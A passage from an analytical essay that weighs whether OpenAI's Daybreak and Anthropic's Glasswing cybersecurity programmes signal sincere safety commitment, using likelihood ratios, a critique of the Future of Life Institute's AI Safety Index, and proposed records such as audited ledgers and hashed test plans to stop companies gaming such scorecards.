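Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 247 are 9% of the ledger, about what a 91.4% success rate would produce. But most of the other findings have not been fixed yet, so the share of withdrawals could rise. The maintainer of curl, a common tool for transferring data, had a worse experience, as only one of five reported flaws was a real security problem.

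### Scoring both programmes

| Signal | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Unknown: the net cost could be $70 million or $570 million | Unfavourable: $104 million at most, or 1.2% of Anthropic's computing bill for half a year |
| Delivery | Unknown: no running total, and the six months end in March 2027 | Favourable: cash donated, report early, public ledger, though some figures conflict |
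| Timing | Unfavourable: same day as Astra, weeks after the break-in | Unfavourable: same day as Mythos Preview, during talks with US officials about its hacking ability |
| Recipients' freedom | Unknown: OpenAI's announcement gives no terms on what recipients may say | Unknown: Anthropic's announcement gives no such terms either, though a maintainer has criticised the results |
| Funder's own products | Unfavourable: the tools look for flaws in recipients' systems | Unfavourable: the model looks for flaws in other organisations' software |

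Both marks for size depend on whether the cost exceeds what looking responsible might be worth to the company. If that benefit is worth 0.1% of the company's value, OpenAI's threshold is about $852 million. The full $1 billion would exceed it, but the estimated costs would not, and OpenAI hasn't published the actual cost. Glasswing could pass only if Anthropic were worth less than $104 billion, but Anthropic expected to keep more than that from its share sale alone.

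If each favourable mark adds one point and each unfavourable mark subtracts one, Daybreak and Glasswing both score −2, although Anthropic has reported far more about what happened in Glasswing than OpenAI has about Daybreak. Anthropic loses a point for size because it published enough for outsiders to see that Glasswing is small, while OpenAI loses none because nobody can value the amount in Daybreak. Under this rule, a company could improve its score by publishing less.

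### Two signals that repeat each other

Likelihood ratios avoid some of this trouble, because an uninformative signal has a ratio of 1. An observer can multiply the ratios of several signals, but only if the signals are independent within each group, meaning that having one signal doesn't make another more or less likely among sincere funders or among insincere ones.

Suppose there are 100 sincere funders and 100 insincere ones. As in the earlier example, 60 of the sincere funders and 30 of the insincere ones let recipients publish without approval, a ratio of 2. Suppose also that 60 sincere funders and 30 insincere ones describe their grants as "unrestricted", which is again a ratio of 2. If the two signals were independent within each group, 36 sincere funders (60% of 60) and nine insincere ones (30% of 30) would show both. The combined ratio would be 36/9, or 4, so an observer who started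 at even odds would put the probability of sincerity at 80% after seeing both signals.

In practice, a funder that gives up the right to approve papers usually also calls its grants unrestricted. Suppose that 54 of the sincere funders and 24 of the insincere ones show both signals. The combined ratio is then 54/24, or 2.25, which gives a 69% probability that the funder is sincere. One signal alone gives 67%, so the second adds only two percentage points, because it mostly repeats the first. Multiplying the two signals' ratios would have given 4 and added 13 points.

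The general rule is:

combined ratio = ratio of the first signal × ratio of the second among funders that already show the first

In the example, 54 of the 60 sincere funders with the first signal also have the second (90%), as do 24 of the 30 insincere ones (80%). The second ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, and multiplying it by the first ratio, 2, gives 2.25. Nobody has such counts for AI developers, but an observer can still ask how much the second fact would surprise someone who already knew the first.

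The decision to give product access explains why the money in both cybersecurity programmes doesn't pay for tests of the funder's models, why the size is hard to value, and why the announcement came with a new model. An observer who counted all three in full against the company would be counting the same decision three times.

Signals can also be stronger evidence together than separately. Inside access and the right to publish, for example, might each have a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, and multiplying them would give 1.21. But a funder that allows both takes a much larger risk than one that allows only one of them, so the true combined ratio might be 5. A checklist that scores access and publication separately can therefore miss the best evidence.

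As a rough judgement, product access might have a ratio of 0.8 in both programmes, because it would attract an insincere company somewhat more than a sincere one. Timing might have a ratio of 0.9. Multiplying these gives 0.72 for Daybreak, which moves an observer from even odds to a 42% probability of sincerity. Anthropic's donations and early report deserve a further ratio of about 1.3, the figure suggested earlier for keeping a modest promise, which brings Glasswing's total to 0.94, or 48%. These ratios are guesses, and another observer could easily rank the two programmes the other way round. With these figures, neither programme should change anyone's mind much about its funder's sincerity, however useful the repaired software turns out to be.

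### What to do with missing facts

How to treat an unknown depends on why the fact is missing. In October 2026, outsiders couldn't have expected a final account of a programme that runs until March, so its absence had a ratio of 1. If OpenAI still hasn't published one in the summer of 2027, its absence will be evidence. Suppose that half of sincere funders and 80% of insincere ones would have published nothing by then. The ratio would be 50/80, or about 0.63, which would lower an observer's probability that the funder is sincere from 50% to 38%.

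A public list of the small water companies that use Daybreak might help attackers choose targets, so even a sincere funder would keep it private. The missing list is therefore poor evidence of safety-washing. A missing dollar total is better evidence, because publishing the total wouldn't help any attacker.

An observer should also avoid filling gaps with zeros, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored the White House commitments, or with the company's average on other signals. A zero counts secrecy as failure, while an average is accurate only if the company behaves equally well where nobody can look. The observer can give a range instead. Three of Daybreak's five signals are unknown. If each could turn out to have a ratio between 0.5 and 2, the 42% could become anything from 8% to 85%. That range is a bit too wide, because size and delivery overlap, but it summarises the evidence more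 fairly than 42% alone.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to combine many facts about AI companies. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index grades nine companies on their general safety practices, not on sincerity or funding, but it has the same problems of overlap and missing data.

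The 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover the Hugging Face break-in or Daybreak for Frontline Defenders. It gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who graded each company from A+ to F in the domains they knew about. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades.

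One indicator covers support for outside safety research, which is the part of the index closest to AI defence funding.

| Company | Grade | Score out of 4.3 | Main support for outside research listed in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Fellowships, mentoring, credits (usually $1,000 per researcher) |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, mentoring, credits of up to $1,000 |
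| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | A research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, mentoring |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Early access for outside evaluators |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | Downloadable models |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | Downloadable models |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | None found |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | Downloadable models |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Downloadable models |

Anthropic came first in five domains and OpenAI in risk assessment. Preparing for extreme risks from future AI was the weakest domain, or nearly the weakest, for all nine companies, and the best grade there was D+. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development at certain danger thresholds. A small difference in score can change a letter grade when a larger one does not. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points but got the same C as Google DeepMind, which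 scored 0.27 points less.

Support for outside research is one of four indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it makes up about 4% of the overall grade, and a company that doubled its grants would barely change its grade. The entry for Google DeepMind's fund relies on a listing on another website rather than a Google document, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual company claims.

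Critics object to the people doing the grading as well as the method. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. In early 2026 the institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. Worried reviewers may well grade harshly, but this would tend to lower every company's grade and wouldn't necessarily change the ranking.

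Two indicators are harder to defend. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its own survey and, since its *AI Safety Index* (2025), for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence that the institute itself issued. A company can be careful about safety and still disagree with that statement. With equal weights, these two indicators can move the overall score by at most 0.14 points, which is too little to change the order of the top four but could have given OpenAI a C+.

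Mistral, a French developer, told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Mistral has a point, because a business that leaves safety controls to its customers will have fewer company-wide procedures to show reviewers. But the index does record the benefit of such releases, as a form of deep access for researchers. Mistral was also one of four companies, out of nine, that didn't answer the survey, where it might have explained its approach. The institute concedes that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

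The index also counts some facts twice. Companies get credit in the information sharing domain for following a 2024 pledge to publish a safety framework (a plan for handling severe risks), and the reviewers grade those frameworks in a separate domain. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the seven reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh grader lowered a score.

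*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* uses a stricter method. Two researchers independently scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The companies had a week to reply, and on average they clarified or corrected their disclosures on about 19 indicators. This process makes the scores easier to check, but they measure how much companies disclose, so a company that fully disclosed bad practices could still score well.

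Two scorecards can rank the same companies differently without either being wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored only the written frameworks, on 65 criteria, and put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall but only slightly ahead on frameworks (C against C−), so most of the overall gap comes from other practices. The index doesn't certify that any particular model is safe, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* explains, and it doesn't measure motive either.

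### How to game the signals

Companies can use any published scorecard to learn what to imitate. They have at least one easy way to look good on each of the five signals, and for each signal, a public record would make that harder.

| Signal | How a company could game it | Record that would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Value credits at list price and count discounts as gifts | Audited yearly accounts of cash paid, credits used and what recipients paid |
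| Delivery | Publish a flattering total and update the details late | A dated ledger of awards and payments that keeps its old versions |
| Timing | Hold approved grants until a convenient week | The date on which managers approved each grant |
| Recipients' freedom | Fund gentle critics, or restrict recipients in private agreements | The full agreements and a list of grants that ended early |
| Funder's own products | Pay for easy tests and bury bad results | A register of tests, with an entry for each before it starts |

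Without these records, the insincere Dunmore could do well on four signals for $20 million. It could pay the whole sum in cash and on time, choose a quiet week, and attach no conditions. Most of the money could go to food banks, and a small part could pay a laboratory to test an old model that Dunmore plans to retire next month. Every statement in its press release would be true. A register would reveal the weakness because it would list the model and the test date.

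Garrity could compare Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' only because Anthropic's ledger included both. If Anthropic had published Claude's ratings alone, its model would have looked considerably better. But the company had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so the dates on which it supposedly revealed each flaw were misleading. That may have been carelessness, but a company could do the same thing deliberately to hide a slow start. If the ledger's old versions stayed public, anyone could check what it contained in June, which would prevent this.

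Size is probably the easiest signal to fix. In March 2027, OpenAI could publish four numbers: the list value of the Daybreak access recipients used, the amount they paid for it, the cost of serving them, and the cash OpenAI spent on training and support. It could group recipients by type, such as water systems or banks, and let an auditor check the names in private. Outsiders would then know whether the $1 billion was closer to $570 million or $70 million, and attackers would learn nothing useful.

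Bad test results are harder to bring into the open, because a company can just not mention a test. In April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details of many unrepaired flaws, and the same method could help here. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer derives from a text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash, but changing even one letter of the text produces a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can confirm that it had them in April and hasn't altered them since.

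A developer could do the same with plans for testing its own models. It would publish the hash of each plan before the test, and the plan itself a year later with the result. If Dunmore published 40 hashes and only 25 results, outsiders would know that 15 were missing and could ask for them by date. Dunmore could still run tests without publishing their hashes, so an auditor or a staff member with legal protection would have to confirm that the list was complete.
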